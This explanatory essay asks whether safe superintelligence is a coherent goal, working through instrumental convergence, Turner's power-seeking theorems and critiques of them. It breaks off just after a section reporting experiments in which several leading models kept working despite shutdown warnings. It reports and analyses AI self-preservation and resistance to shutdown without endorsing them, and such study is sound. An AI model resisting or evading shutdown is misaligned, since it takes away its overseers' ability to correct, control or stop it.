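# Is safe superintelligence a coherent goal? The arguments from instrumental goals, evolution and game theory

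## What "safe superintelligence" means and how a goal can be incoherent

Safe superintelligence is the goal of building artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks without causing a catastrophe. Several large AI companies pursue some version of it, and one company has taken it as its name. Some critics think the two words contradict each other. Others think that no method could ever achieve both, that the safety would not last, or that today's developers are likely to fail. People often treat these objections as one, but each needs its own evidence, and a good answer to one can leave the others unanswered.

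### The basic terms

Definitions of superintelligence differ mainly in how capable a system must be to qualify. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, uses the word for AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, as Hardin (2026) explains in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. *The Problem* (2024), a position paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reserves it for AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. Both definitions cover only performance, not what the system aims at or who can stop it.

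US officials now use the term much more loosely. In September 2026 President Trump ordered the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). An email spam filter is a Super Intelligence in this sense, so safe ones have existed for decades. The dispute over whether safe superintelligence is a coherent goal is about the more demanding sense.

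An agent is a system that picks its actions by their expected effect on some outcome. For example, a program that books a trip and finds another flight when the airline cancels the first one is an agent. Saying that an agent "wants" an outcome describes this behaviour and doesn't imply that the agent has feelings. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with its other goals. A person who wants to see the sea may want a train ticket to get there, but will stop wanting the ticket if a friend offers a lift. Much of the critics' case depends on this distinction, because agents with very different final goals might share instrumental ones such as survival and resources, a thesis known as instrumental convergence.

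Alignment is the fit between what an AI system aims at and what the people it serves want or value. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, uses "goal alignment" for whether a system tries to accomplish the goal that people set it, and "value alignment" for whether it holds to high-level principles and applies them sensibly when instructions conflict or the situation is new. A system could have strong goal alignment and no value alignment, and it would then help a user who wanted to poison someone.

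Oversight means checking what a system does, including how it reasons, and blocking an action or shutting the system down when something looks wrong. Oversight and alignment can each make up for some of the other's failures. Pachocki judges that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

### Who holds the goal

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. in 2024. The company describes itself as having "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and plans to raise capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead of them. By August 2026 it had raised $7 billion and may have been close to showing a first product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

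Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that early versions of "true superintelligence" might be only a couple of years away (Fortune, 2026). In November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, gave human empowerment and control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far superintelligence should be allowed to surpass people. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Altman and Brockman left open where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories respect it, and what would happen to a laboratory that did not.

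Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes of building AI safely and does not call the goal superintelligence, though the AI in question is already "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that safe development is possible and that the company would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have both named a condition under which they would give up the project, which makes the theoretical arguments more important. A sound proof that safe superintelligence is impossible would, by Amodei's account, be a reason for Anthropic to stop, but an argument that it is difficult would not, since everyone involved already agrees that it is.

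### Several things "safe" can mean

In the most demanding sense, a safe superintelligence cannot do harm at all. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, comes close to this meaning in a comment that Hardin quotes. He says scientists must find out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people" before advancing to superintelligence. Bengio may intend something weaker, but read literally, this standard excludes almost any useful machine. For example, a system that can give medical advice can also give bad advice, as a doctor can.

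GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* quotes Sutskever as saying that Safe Superintelligence Inc. means "safe like nuclear safety", as opposed to "trust and safety", the internet industry's name for content moderation. Nuclear engineers design a plant to make a meltdown very unlikely, without promising that it can never happen, and then argue with regulators about how low the probability must be. Amodei similarly says that nobody can reduce the risks of AI to zero, but that the right choices can make them very small. In this sense, a safe superintelligence is one with an acceptably low probability of catastrophe. This definition doesn't settle what probability is acceptable or who gets to accept it on everyone else's behalf.

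OpenAI's recent statements emphasize human control, meaning that people should be able to correct, limit and shut down the system, and keep that ability as it improves. Lasting human control does not rule out terrible outcomes. A government could use a perfectly controllable superintelligence to crush its opponents.

The reverse is also conceivable. A superintelligence might be beyond anyone's power to stop and still treat people well, because it values their welfare and freedom. Such a system would need to hold human values whether or not it believed that humans were supervising it. Pachocki wants future systems to have this property, but also wants humans to stay in charge. Altman and Brockman distinguish alignment from control in a passage that Faisal (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. They write that even with perfect alignment,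 "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Whether a benevolent but unstoppable system counts as safe depends on whether losing control is itself the catastrophe or only a likely route to one, which thoughtful people disagree about and no experiment will settle.

These differences affect what a proof can rule out. Proving that no AI can be perfectly harmless refutes a standard that Amodei has already disclaimed. If someone proved that humans cannot keep control of a superintelligence, that would seriously undermine OpenAI's version of the goal, but it would not settle whether the uncontrolled system might turn out well.

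### What "long-term" adds

A risk that looks tolerable for one year can make failure likely over a century. Suppose a world with superintelligence has a 1% chance of irrecoverable failure each year. The chance of avoiding such a failure for 100 years is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance falls to about 50% after 69 years.

More generally, if p₁ is the risk in the first year, p₂ is the risk in the second year given that the first went well, and so on, the chance of surviving T years is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_T). For any constant yearly risk above zero, this product shrinks towards zero as T grows.

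| Yearly risk of irrecoverable failure | Survival after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1%, constant | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01%, constant | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% at first, then 5% lower each year than the year before | 82% | 82% | 82% |

The bottom row starts with the same risk as the top one, but its yearly risks add up to a finite total, about 20 percentage points over all of time, so most of the danger lies in the early decades. The mathematical condition for lasting safety is that the risks fall fast enough for their sum to stay finite. If they fall too slowly, for example if the risk in year t is 1% divided by t, the sum grows without limit and the chance of survival still approaches zero, although so slowly that it is about 87% after a million years.

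Long-term survival also depends on the kind of risk the 1% represents. Suppose experts give a 20% chance that a design has a hidden flaw, a flawed design has a 5% chance of failing each year, and a sound one never fails. The risk in the first year is again 1%. But the chance of surviving 100 years is about 80%, because the uncertainty is about a single fact, whether the design is flawed, and each year without a failure makes it more likely that the design is sound. The 37% figure applies only if there is a new, independent 1% risk every year. Anyone who argues that safety cannot last therefore has to identify something that keeps producing new danger, such as competition, copying errors or slow changes in a system's goals.

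### Four charges against the goal

Strictly speaking, "incoherent" fits only the complaint that the goal is contradictory. A goal is contradictory when its own description makes it logically impossible to achieve. Finding the largest whole number is such a goal, because adding one to any whole number gives a larger one. Describing a single consistent case is enough to refute a charge of contradiction, even if nobody can build it.

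The actor Stephen Fry comes close to this charge in another comment quoted by Hardin, saying that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. But the institute defines superintelligence as outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks, which doesn't rule out human control. A chess program can beat every grandmaster and still resign whenever its owner presses a key. Chess is a narrow domain, so this is no evidence that a general system would be as obedient. Still, showing a contradiction requires a further premise, such as that a less capable being can never control a more capable one, and that premise needs its own argument because it is a claim about the world.

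Rowson (2026), in *AGI*, writes of a "self-contradiction" in attempts to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities. But Rowson goes on to argue for different priorities and to doubt that alignment will hold up at scale. Rowson's argument is that safety depends on choosing the right goals for AI, and that people have chosen the wrong one by pursuing general intelligence, when the world's major problems mostly come from greed, delusion and perverse incentives. Someone could accept this argument and still think an aligned AGI is possible.

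A perpetual motion machine is hopeless for another reason. Its design contains no logical contradiction, but the laws of thermodynamics forbid such a machine, so the goal is impossible in principle. To refute a charge of this kind, a defender must find an error in the proof or, better, achieve the goal.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that humans can never fully control advanced AI. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that alignment is impossible because no set of tests can rule out a misaligned goal that shows itself only later. Yampolskiy's claim is about full control, and partial control might be enough to keep the probability of catastrophe low. Arvan allows that societies could get "adequately aligned" behaviour from AI the way they get it from people,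 through police, military and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad. That leaves some room for safety in the nuclear engineer's sense, at least while the systems are weak enough to be deterred.

People can reach some goals but not keep them, as when a child builds a sandcastle below the high-tide line. Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of AI safety research, and the philosopher Forrest Landry argue that safe superintelligence is such a goal. Ellen's *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* argues that an AI that maintains itself must keep replacing worn-out hardware, and that natural selection would then act on the variants inside it, even if it were one centralised system. This argument allows for a superintelligence that is safe at first, but is otherwise as sweeping as a claim of impossibility. A defender could answer it by showing that the yearly risk falls fast enough. A defender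 could also point to its limited scope, because Ellen's subject is "fully autonomous" AI, which can keep itself going without any humans. A superintelligence that depends on human-run factories for its chips falls outside that definition, at least until people give it control of the factories.

The remaining charge is that the goal is attainable but unlikely to be achieved. A novice who sets out across the Atlantic in a home-made boat has a coherent goal, and other people have achieved it, but the novice will probably drown. One lucky crossing would not prove the critics wrong, but evidence of better odds would, such as a sturdier boat or a long record of crossings in similar boats.

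MIRI belongs in this group, although its language is the bleakest. Its researchers expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". Because this prediction is limited to present methods, a real advance in understanding would count against it, whereas no such advance could count against a proof that safe superintelligence is impossible.

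### A conditional position

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, as Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The signatories call for a ban on building superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and the public firmly supports it. Early signatories included Bengio, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The institute now lists about 134,000 signatures. In a US poll it released alongside the Statement, 64% of respondents said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable.

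The Statement sets conditions for building superintelligence and does not declare the goal incoherent. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, denied that it was a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense, and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. Its wording also supports one side of the dispute over what "safe" means, because it requires control as well as safety. A benevolent superintelligence that nobody could stop would not qualify.

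People with quite different objections can sign such a text, but they should expect different things from it. If MIRI is right, the prohibition could end once researchers have much better methods and can show that they work. If Yampolskiy is right and the signatories mean full control, the condition will never be met, so the seemingly temporary prohibition will be permanent.

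## Why a capable agent might protect itself

The best-known argument against safe superintelligence begins with the claim that an AI system has a reason to stay on, almost whatever its goal is. If people switch it off halfway, the goal will probably go unfinished. The argument doesn't assume that the system fears death or resents its makers.

The off switch gets so much attention because it is the usual answer to other worries about AI. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) argues that an AI that sought power in other ways but accepted shutdown would probably do limited damage, since people would switch it off as soon as they noticed. This is optimistic about how quickly people would notice. But if the switch didn't work either, people would have few other ways to limit the damage.

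### The argument in premises

In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) made the argument with a chess-playing robot. "Without special precautions, it will resist being turned off", Omohundro writes in the opening, which Clark (2026) reprints in *The Veto Variable*. Omohundro deliberately chose a tame example. According to *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), another speaker had ended a talk on the ethics of military robots by suggesting that the audience might rather hear about chess machines.

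In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) generalized the example into the thesis of instrumental convergence. He listed self-preservation first among the shared instrumental goals. He paired this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. For example, a brilliant AI could want only to count the grains of sand on one island. If the orthogonality thesis is right, intelligence alone won't make a system care about people.

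The argument about shutdown then runs as follows:

1. The agent has a final goal that takes time to achieve.
2. For a wide range of such goals and situations, the agent achieves more if it keeps running than if people shut it down.
3. So staying on has instrumental value for agents with a wide range of final goals.
4. A capable agent recognises what has instrumental value, and acts on it when the benefits exceed the costs.
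5. For many of these agents, the benefits of preventing shutdown exceed the costs.
6. So capable agents with a wide range of final goals will tend to resist shutdown.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that a nine-year-old nephew understands the logic and explains it to friends, while adults at lectures have angrily disputed it. The nephew is right about steps 1 to 3, but the adults may have been objecting to step 5, where most of the serious disagreement lies.

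Bostrom's wording allows for that disagreement. Agents that place no final value on survival would still care about it "instrumentally to some degree", but that degree may be too small to justify fighting off an operator. Bostrom also points out that software can copy itself, so an agent may care little about the survival of one particular copy as long as something with the same goal continues to exist. Bostrom also dislikes Omohundro's word "drive". Most people file their tax returns without having a drive to do so, and they would stop if not filing had no consequences.

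Later restatements are often less careful. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, write that instrumental goals such as self-preservation are likely to emerge "no matter the initial goal". This is too strong, because a system whose only goal is to switch itself off has no reason to resist shutdown, nor does one that only has to deliver a letter by noon need to protect itself after that.

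### When resistance pays

A small model makes step 5 easier to examine. Let p be the chance that people will shut the agent down if it doesn't resist. Let V be how much better its goal is met if it keeps running than if they shut it down. Let c be the effort, resources and risk involved in resisting, and let w be the weight the agent gives to obeying, meaning how bad it considers resistance in itself. Assume for now that resistance always works.

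An agent that leaves the switch alone loses V with probability p, which is an expected loss of p × V. An agent that resists pays c + w for certain. So it resists when

p × V > c + w.

With p = 0.1, V = 100, c = 5 and w = 0, the left side is 10 and the right side is 5, so the agent resists. If w is 10 instead, the right side is 15, so the agent leaves the switch alone.

| Situation | p × V | c + w | Does it resist? |
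|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1, V = 100, c = 5, w = 0 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| The same, but with w = 10 | 10 | 15 | No |
| w = 10, and greater capability cuts c to 1 | 10 | 11 | No |
| w = 10, c = 1, and greater capability also doubles V to 200 | 20 | 11 | Yes |
| w = 10, c = 5, V = 100, but shutdown is now certain (p = 1) | 100 | 15 | Yes |
| w = 0, c = 5, p = 0.1, but a replacement would do 95% as well (V = 5) | 0.5 | 5 | No |

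Greater capability lowers c, because a better planner finds easier ways to stay on, such as running a spare copy elsewhere. But planning well doesn't by itself change w, which is part of what the agent wants. This is the orthogonality thesis applied to obedience. Making a system smarter won't give it a high w or automatically remove one it already has.

*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess (w = 0). If the roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, the robot gains a reason to kill the roboticist, because nothing in its goal counts against murder. The argument is correct for that robot, but it leaves open why a real system would have chess as its only goal.

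A modest w is not enough to keep the agent from resisting shutdown. In the example, w = 10 stops the agent from taking precautions against a 10% chance of shutdown. But once an operator is reaching for the switch, p is 1, and w has to be at least 95 to keep the agent from interfering. The required weight also grows with V, so designers have to give a more capable system a stronger commitment to obeying, or else a rule that excludes resistance whatever the stakes.

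Giving an agent a small, finite goal may not solve the problem, even though it keeps V low. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep recounting them and checking the count, gaining a tiny amount of confidence each time. V is then minute, but if c and w are both zero, any V above zero is enough for the agent to resist. The worry therefore depends on the agent having almost no reason not to resist. An agent with even a slight preference for leaving people's switches alone would stop at some point, with its 32 paperclips and a reasonable level of certainty.

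Resistance can also fail. If it works with probability q, the benefit falls to q × p × V. With q = 0.3, the agent in the top row of the table would lose 5 by resisting and expect to gain only 3, so it doesn't resist, even though it gives no weight to obeying. Good behaviour in weak systems is therefore hard to interpret. A system may accept shutdown because it values obedience or because it can't prevent the shutdown, and the two look the same from outside.

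The sign of V can change too. An agent that expects people to shut it down only when it is making a mistake might judge that letting them do so serves its goal better. Clark therefore restricts the argument to agents that see no corrective value in human intervention, meaning that they expect it neither to teach them anything nor to catch their errors. This restriction matters because even a competent, confident agent can value correction, just as a surgeon who is sure of the diagnosis still wants a colleague to speak up if she is about to operate on the wrong kidney.

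### Counting the goals that favour staying on

"A wide range of goals" is vague, and for years the argument rested on examples. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) instead proves theorems about Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds made of a list of states. At each step the agent chooses an action, which determines the next state, perhaps with some randomness. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible. The paper proves that when a world has certain symmetries, most reward functions have optimal policies that keep options open, and that this often means avoiding shutdown.

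Suppose an agent can choose to end up in one of four permanent states, which are shutdown, a library, a factory and a garden. The rewards 10, 7, 4 and 0 can be assigned to these states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the 10 in six of them. An agent that cares only about where it ends up will avoid shutdown in the other 18, or three-quarters of the cases.

The proof for larger worlds works by swapping rewards. If shutdown is best under some reward function, exchanging its reward with the library's gives a different reward function, under which the agent goes to the library. The same exchange works with the factory and the garden, and it never produces the same reward function twice. So for every goal that favours shutdown, there are at least three rearranged goals that don't. With n alternatives instead of three, shutdown is best in one case out of n + 1. In the video game Pac-Man, a ghost can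 end the game at once, but a player who avoids it can reach thousands of outcomes, so very few goals make it best to walk into the ghost.

Turner and colleagues use "power" in a narrow sense, defining the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there on average, across many possible goals. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state gets 0.5 on average, while an agent that can choose the better of two states gets about 0.67. An agent can gain power in this sense without anyone else losing it. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower others.

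Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption that the agent behaves optimally, which no real system does. Their argument depends instead on whether the agent is retargetable, meaning that a change of goal can redirect it from one outcome to another. Their example is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. An early learning algorithm called DQN never found its way out of the first room, so no reward placed elsewhere could draw it out. Better algorithms explore the whole level, and under most reward settings they will leave the first room because more outcomes lie outside it. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that more impressive systems are generally more retargetable, and that the danger therefore grows with ability, but they do not claim to have proved this about real AI.

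The theorems show how many goals favour staying on, but not how strongly, and step 5 depends on the strength. In the toy case, with four independent random rewards between 0 and 1, suppose that shutdown is certain unless the agent resists. If resisting doesn't reduce the agent's reward, it is worthwhile for 75% of goals. That share falls to 65% if resisting reduces the reward by 0.1, to 45% at 0.3 and to 27% at 0.5. So even when the theorem's assumptions hold perfectly, a moderate reduction means that most goals no longer favour resistance. A very capable system may lose very little by resisting, though, and then the relevant figure is close to 75%.

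### What the counting takes for granted

The one-in-four result treats every arrangement of the rewards as equally likely. Turner and colleagues say so in a footnote, and they accept that some arrangements may be more likely in practice because designers try to specify good goals. Almost no random string of letters is an English sentence, but people write sentences easily because they choose the letters. Similarly, the share of possible goals that are dangerous is weak evidence about the goals an AI will have if developers can choose them with any precision, though it may be much stronger evidence if they can't.

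The result can also reverse depending on whether rewards attach to actions or to outcomes. In Turner and Tadepalli's example from *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has five actions at the start. Suppose four lead to death and only climbing down the ladder is safe. If goals are random preferences over actions, four out of five goals favour a deadly action. If they are random preferences over where the player ends up, most favour the ladder. Turner and Tadepalli think that agents which care about final outcomes are both more useful and more worrying, which seems right, since people mostly want AI to get results.

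The argument also depends on treating shutdown as a single state. An agent that cares about the wider world can distinguish between many futures in which it is off, such as one where the garden flourishes and one where somebody paves it over. If there are three such futures with the agent off and three with it on, and random goals range over all six, staying on no longer has an advantage. The advantage returns if the agent can steer towards the future it prefers only while it is running. Survival is therefore valuable because it lets the agent influence what happens next, and a good argument has to show how much of that influence the agent would lose by being shut down.

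The strongest theorems also require the agent to care about the long run. An agent that looks only one step ahead compares two possible next states, shutdown and the state it reaches by continuing. If rewards are random, it prefers each one half the time, no matter how many high-reward states it could reach later.

### Random desires and survival

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow grants Bostrom's assumption that a superintelligence's desires are random. He imagines an agent, Sia, that assigns an independent value to every complete way the world could go and chooses whatever has the highest expected value. Gallow proves that Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions. If Sia is simply choosing between staying on and shutting down, and nothing further depends on the choice, there is a 50% chance that it will prefer to stay on.

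This result is compatible with Turner's theorems, though it appears to contradict them. Gallow also finds a bias towards actions that allow more choices later. In one example, Sia is offered a different prize each day, and taking a prize ends the game. With five prizes, one plan is to take the first and the other four are to wait for a later one, so Sia will probably wait. This is the toy case with the library and the garden, spread over several days.

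Gallow points out that the option that leads to more choices isn't always the one most likely to keep an agent alive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If Sia survives, it gets the same choice again. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so random desires are biased towards playing it, which isn't self-protection in any ordinary sense.

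Gallow also finds a bias towards actions that leave less to chance, and another towards keeping present desires. Bostrom predicted the second, and thinks it may matter more than survival for software agents. It could lead an agent to resist a shutdown meant to change its goals. But Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, new technology or self-improvement, and concludes that the results give at best weak support to the prediction that superintelligence ends in catastrophe by default.

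Supporters of the argument can reply that real AI systems don't have random desires. Companies train agents to finish tasks, and finishing a task usually requires staying on until it is done. Clark makes a version of this reply, arguing that shutdown by definition reduces success at any goal that needs the agent to keep operating, so there is no need to count possible goals. Clark quotes Stuart Russell's line that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Shutdown also normally ends all of the agent's choices, unlike Russian roulette, so even Gallow's weaker bias counts against shutdown in most realistic cases.

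This is a good reply, but it gives up the claim that self-protection follows from almost any goal. It relies instead on the kinds of goals developers give their systems, and developers also train those systems to follow instructions and to stop when told. If the argument depends on trained goals, the training that raises w matters as much as the training that raises V.

Gallow also objects to the move from step 3 to step 5. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one because the attempt takes a lot of time and usually fails. Similarly, power might be useful to nearly every agent but not worth pursuing for most of them. For example, a system whose goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would take longer if it first took over a dairy.

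The usual answer is that a superintelligence could gain power at little cost. Gallow doubts that anyone can know this without knowing what the agent wants, since a cost is just something that an agent would rather avoid. The inequality separates two things that the word "cost" covers. The effort and risk of disabling a switch should fall as a system gets better at planning and computer security. The agent's dislike of disabling switches belongs in w, and Gallow is right that we can't infer this dislike from the agent's intelligence. The remaining cost is the time that resistance takes away from the goal, which may be very little for a superintelligence that can run many copies at once.

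### Goals that come from training

Developers reward some behaviour during training, and the resulting system behaves as if it had certain goals, so those goals are not chosen at random. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023), who both worked at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, asked whether the counting argument still holds when goals come from training.

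Krakovna and Kramar start from the fact that training rarely determines a single goal. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "reach the end" both fitted everything that happened in training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Krakovna and Kramar call all the goals that fit an agent's training its "training-compatible goal set", and they assume that the agent's goal is drawn from this set at random.

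Suppose the agent is in an unfamiliar situation, where it can shut down or carry on. Training did not depend on the rewards of the states it can reach from there, so rearranging those rewards produces goals that fit the training equally well. If one of these states is shutdown and the agent can revisit nine others repeatedly, then by the swapping argument at least nine in ten of the rearranged goals lead it to avoid shutdown. In general, the share is at least n/(n + 1), where n is the number of suitable states that the agent can keep revisiting.

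This result arises partly because the agent can collect the reward for shutdown only once, but can collect the reward for another state repeatedly. Future rewards count for less than present ones, so the agent has to be patient enough for the repeated visits to be worth more in total than one immediate visit. For example, if it first reaches a state on its fourth step and returns every four steps, it has to value a reward at more than about 82% of the same reward one step earlier. The model also excludes negative rewards, so the agent can never be in a situation so bad that it would be better off switched off.

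Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes the assumption that all goals consistent with training are equally likely. Someone who came across an unattended pet albino snake could steal it, kill it, use it to scare children or walk away. Most people would walk away, even though they have never been in this situation, because what they learned about theft and cruelty applies to snakes of any colour. If all such goals were equally likely, an AI that had learned not to steal ordinary snakes would have no tendency to leave an albino one alone.

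Thorstad is right about this, and it damages the theorem as a forecast. Modern AI systems learn general concepts and apply them to new cases, often very reliably. Krakovna and Kramar themselves list the random draw among the simplifying assumptions they want future work to relax. They also assume that the agent can never return from the new situation to any state it saw in training, which is an extreme kind of unfamiliarity. A figure like nine in ten describes the model and shouldn't be read as the probability that a trained system will resist.

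But rejecting the random draw doesn't show that the true odds are better. The CoinRun agent generalised consistently and competently, but to the wrong goal. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes a scenario in which staying alive and gaining resources help agents score well during training, so the agents come to value both for their own sake. A system rewarded mostly for finishing long tasks despite obstacles might learn to treat a shutdown as another obstacle, though it may learn to accept shutdown if training includes many shutdown requests and rewards honouring them. Thorstad accepts that current training may include too few such requests, and that adding more would be an improvement.

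So the theorem is best read as a warning that a system can behave well in training and badly elsewhere. To find out whether real systems do, researchers have to put them in unfamiliar situations and threaten to switch them off, as several groups have done.

### Agents with more than one goal

Thorstad's other main objection, to step 2, is that staying on may help with one of an agent's goals but hurt another. Take an assistant that wants to finish a report and also wants to respect its user's wishes. If the user tells it to stop, staying on would help it finish the report but go against the user's wishes. Whether it resists depends on how much it cares about each goal. So showing that survival is useful for a wide range of individual goals doesn't show that it is useful for a wide range of combinations of goals.

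In terms of the inequality, this objection is that w might be large. It is a fair criticism of any version of the argument that sets w to zero without saying so, as the chess robot example does. The best reply is that only some kinds of concern for people raise w. Suppose a medical AI cares about its patients and calculates that it will save a thousand lives next year. That concern makes V larger, which gives the AI a stronger reason to stop a hospital administrator from switching it off. Respect for people's decisions, including bad ones, instead raises w and so gives the AI a reason to allow the shutdown.

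Clark argues that an AI that truly aims at human welfare has no reason to wipe out humanity, because that would destroy what it values. But it might still persuade its overseers, make itself indispensable or control what they see, until they are unlikely ever to shut it down. Clark allows that the AI's goal could rule this out if it counted people's informed control over their own affairs as part of their welfare. The argument also assumes that the AI sees no value in oversight as a way to correct its mistakes, though a modest and well-informed AI might well see some.

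Thorstad points out another gap in the argument. To support fears of extinction, it must show that agents would resist shutdown in the particular situations where continuing would lead to catastrophe. But a catastrophe would defeat most of the goals that people would give an AI. An agent meant to rebook customers' flights, for example, would have no flights to rebook if its customers were dead. Thorstad's dog sometimes disobeys, but this doesn't suggest that it would eat its owner.

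How reassuring this is depends on the agent's goals. Bostrom's example, a system whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi, would lose nothing from human extinction if it could keep the computers running. A system that places real weight on people would have a powerful reason to stop if it recognised the danger, but it might not recognise it. An agent that is confident in its own plan may think the operators are mistaken, and it may sometimes have good evidence, which makes the situation harder to judge. Still, as Thorstad points out, supporters of the argument need to show that training will produce capable systems that put too little weight on human wishes and human survival. Instrumental convergence doesn't show this, but it explains why the consequences would be so bad if training did produce such systems.

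### Which charge the argument supports

The argument can't support one of the four charges against safe superintelligence, that the goal is contradictory. An agent for which c + w always exceeds p × V is a consistent counterexample. Turner and Tadepalli include a crude one, a "stubborn" decision-maker that picks the same outcome whatever its reward settings. It would be useless as an assistant. But a useful agent that gives overriding weight to shutdown requests isn't contradictory either, though whether anyone can build one that stays useful is a design question.

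The argument also does not show that safe superintelligence is impossible in principle. Its conclusions are about what "most" goals favour or what agents "tend" to do, and Omohundro's original claim applies to systems built without special precautions. Bostrom says that deliberate effort might produce a superintelligence that values human welfare. A share of n/(n + 1) leaves some goals under which the agent accepts shutdown, however large n becomes. Developers need to find one of those goals and instil it reliably.

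The claim that safety could not last requires a continuing source of new danger, which instrumental convergence doesn't provide by itself. A company that trains a new system every three months could provide one, because each system might develop dangerous goals. If each system had an independent 1% chance of resisting successfully and with disastrous results, the chance of getting through ten years, or 40 systems, without such a disaster would be about 67%. But the risk per system could fall as developers learn from earlier ones, or rise as costs drop and V grows. Instrumental convergence alone doesn't determine which will happen. It also gives an agent reasons to preserve whatever goals it already has, including good ones.

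The argument does support the remaining charge, that safe superintelligence is attainable but unlikely. It shows that a machine with a harmless task isn't necessarily harmless, and that a machine won't be obedient unless something makes it so. It doesn't establish how unlikely success is. Turner's thesis put the chance that unaligned AI wipes out humanity within fifty years at roughly 70%, while stating that it would not lay out the full case for that number. The theorems don't imply any such figure. To get one, we would have to estimate how often training produces systems with too small a w, and how often people would fail to notice before those systems became able to act on it.

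## What AI systems have done when facing shutdown

If the argument from instrumental goals is right, AI systems will become more inclined to protect themselves as they get better at planning, unless their training or instructions give them enough reason not to. Since 2025, several groups have tested this by giving language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, a simulated job and then threatening to switch them off. Some models resisted, often at very high rates. But the rates changed so much with the wording of the instructions, and with modest extra training, that a stable desire to survive is a poor explanation for most of these results.

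### Mathematics problems and a shutdown warning

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), of the nonprofit Palisade Research, asked thirteen leading models to solve a list of mathematics problems one at a time. Partway through, the researchers warned the model in a message that requesting the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, who treats this as the most comprehensive study of its kind, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

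Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, since the researchers had told the models to finish a task and given them no reason to think shutdown would do more than interrupt it. Under the earlier inequality, an agent resists if p × V > c + w. Here, shutdown was certain and nobody had given the models a reason to put much weight on accepting it.

When the researchers instructed the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when they added that it should comply even if this interfered with its current task. The rate fell to 2% when they said that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

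These results only partly support the prediction about capability. The most capable models resisted shutdown most when they had no instructions about it. But GPT-5 was no weaker than Grok 4, and one plain instruction was enough to stop GPT-5 from resisting. That gap between the two models is more likely to come from how their companies trained them to weigh instructions than from differences in ability.

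### The same test with clearer instructions

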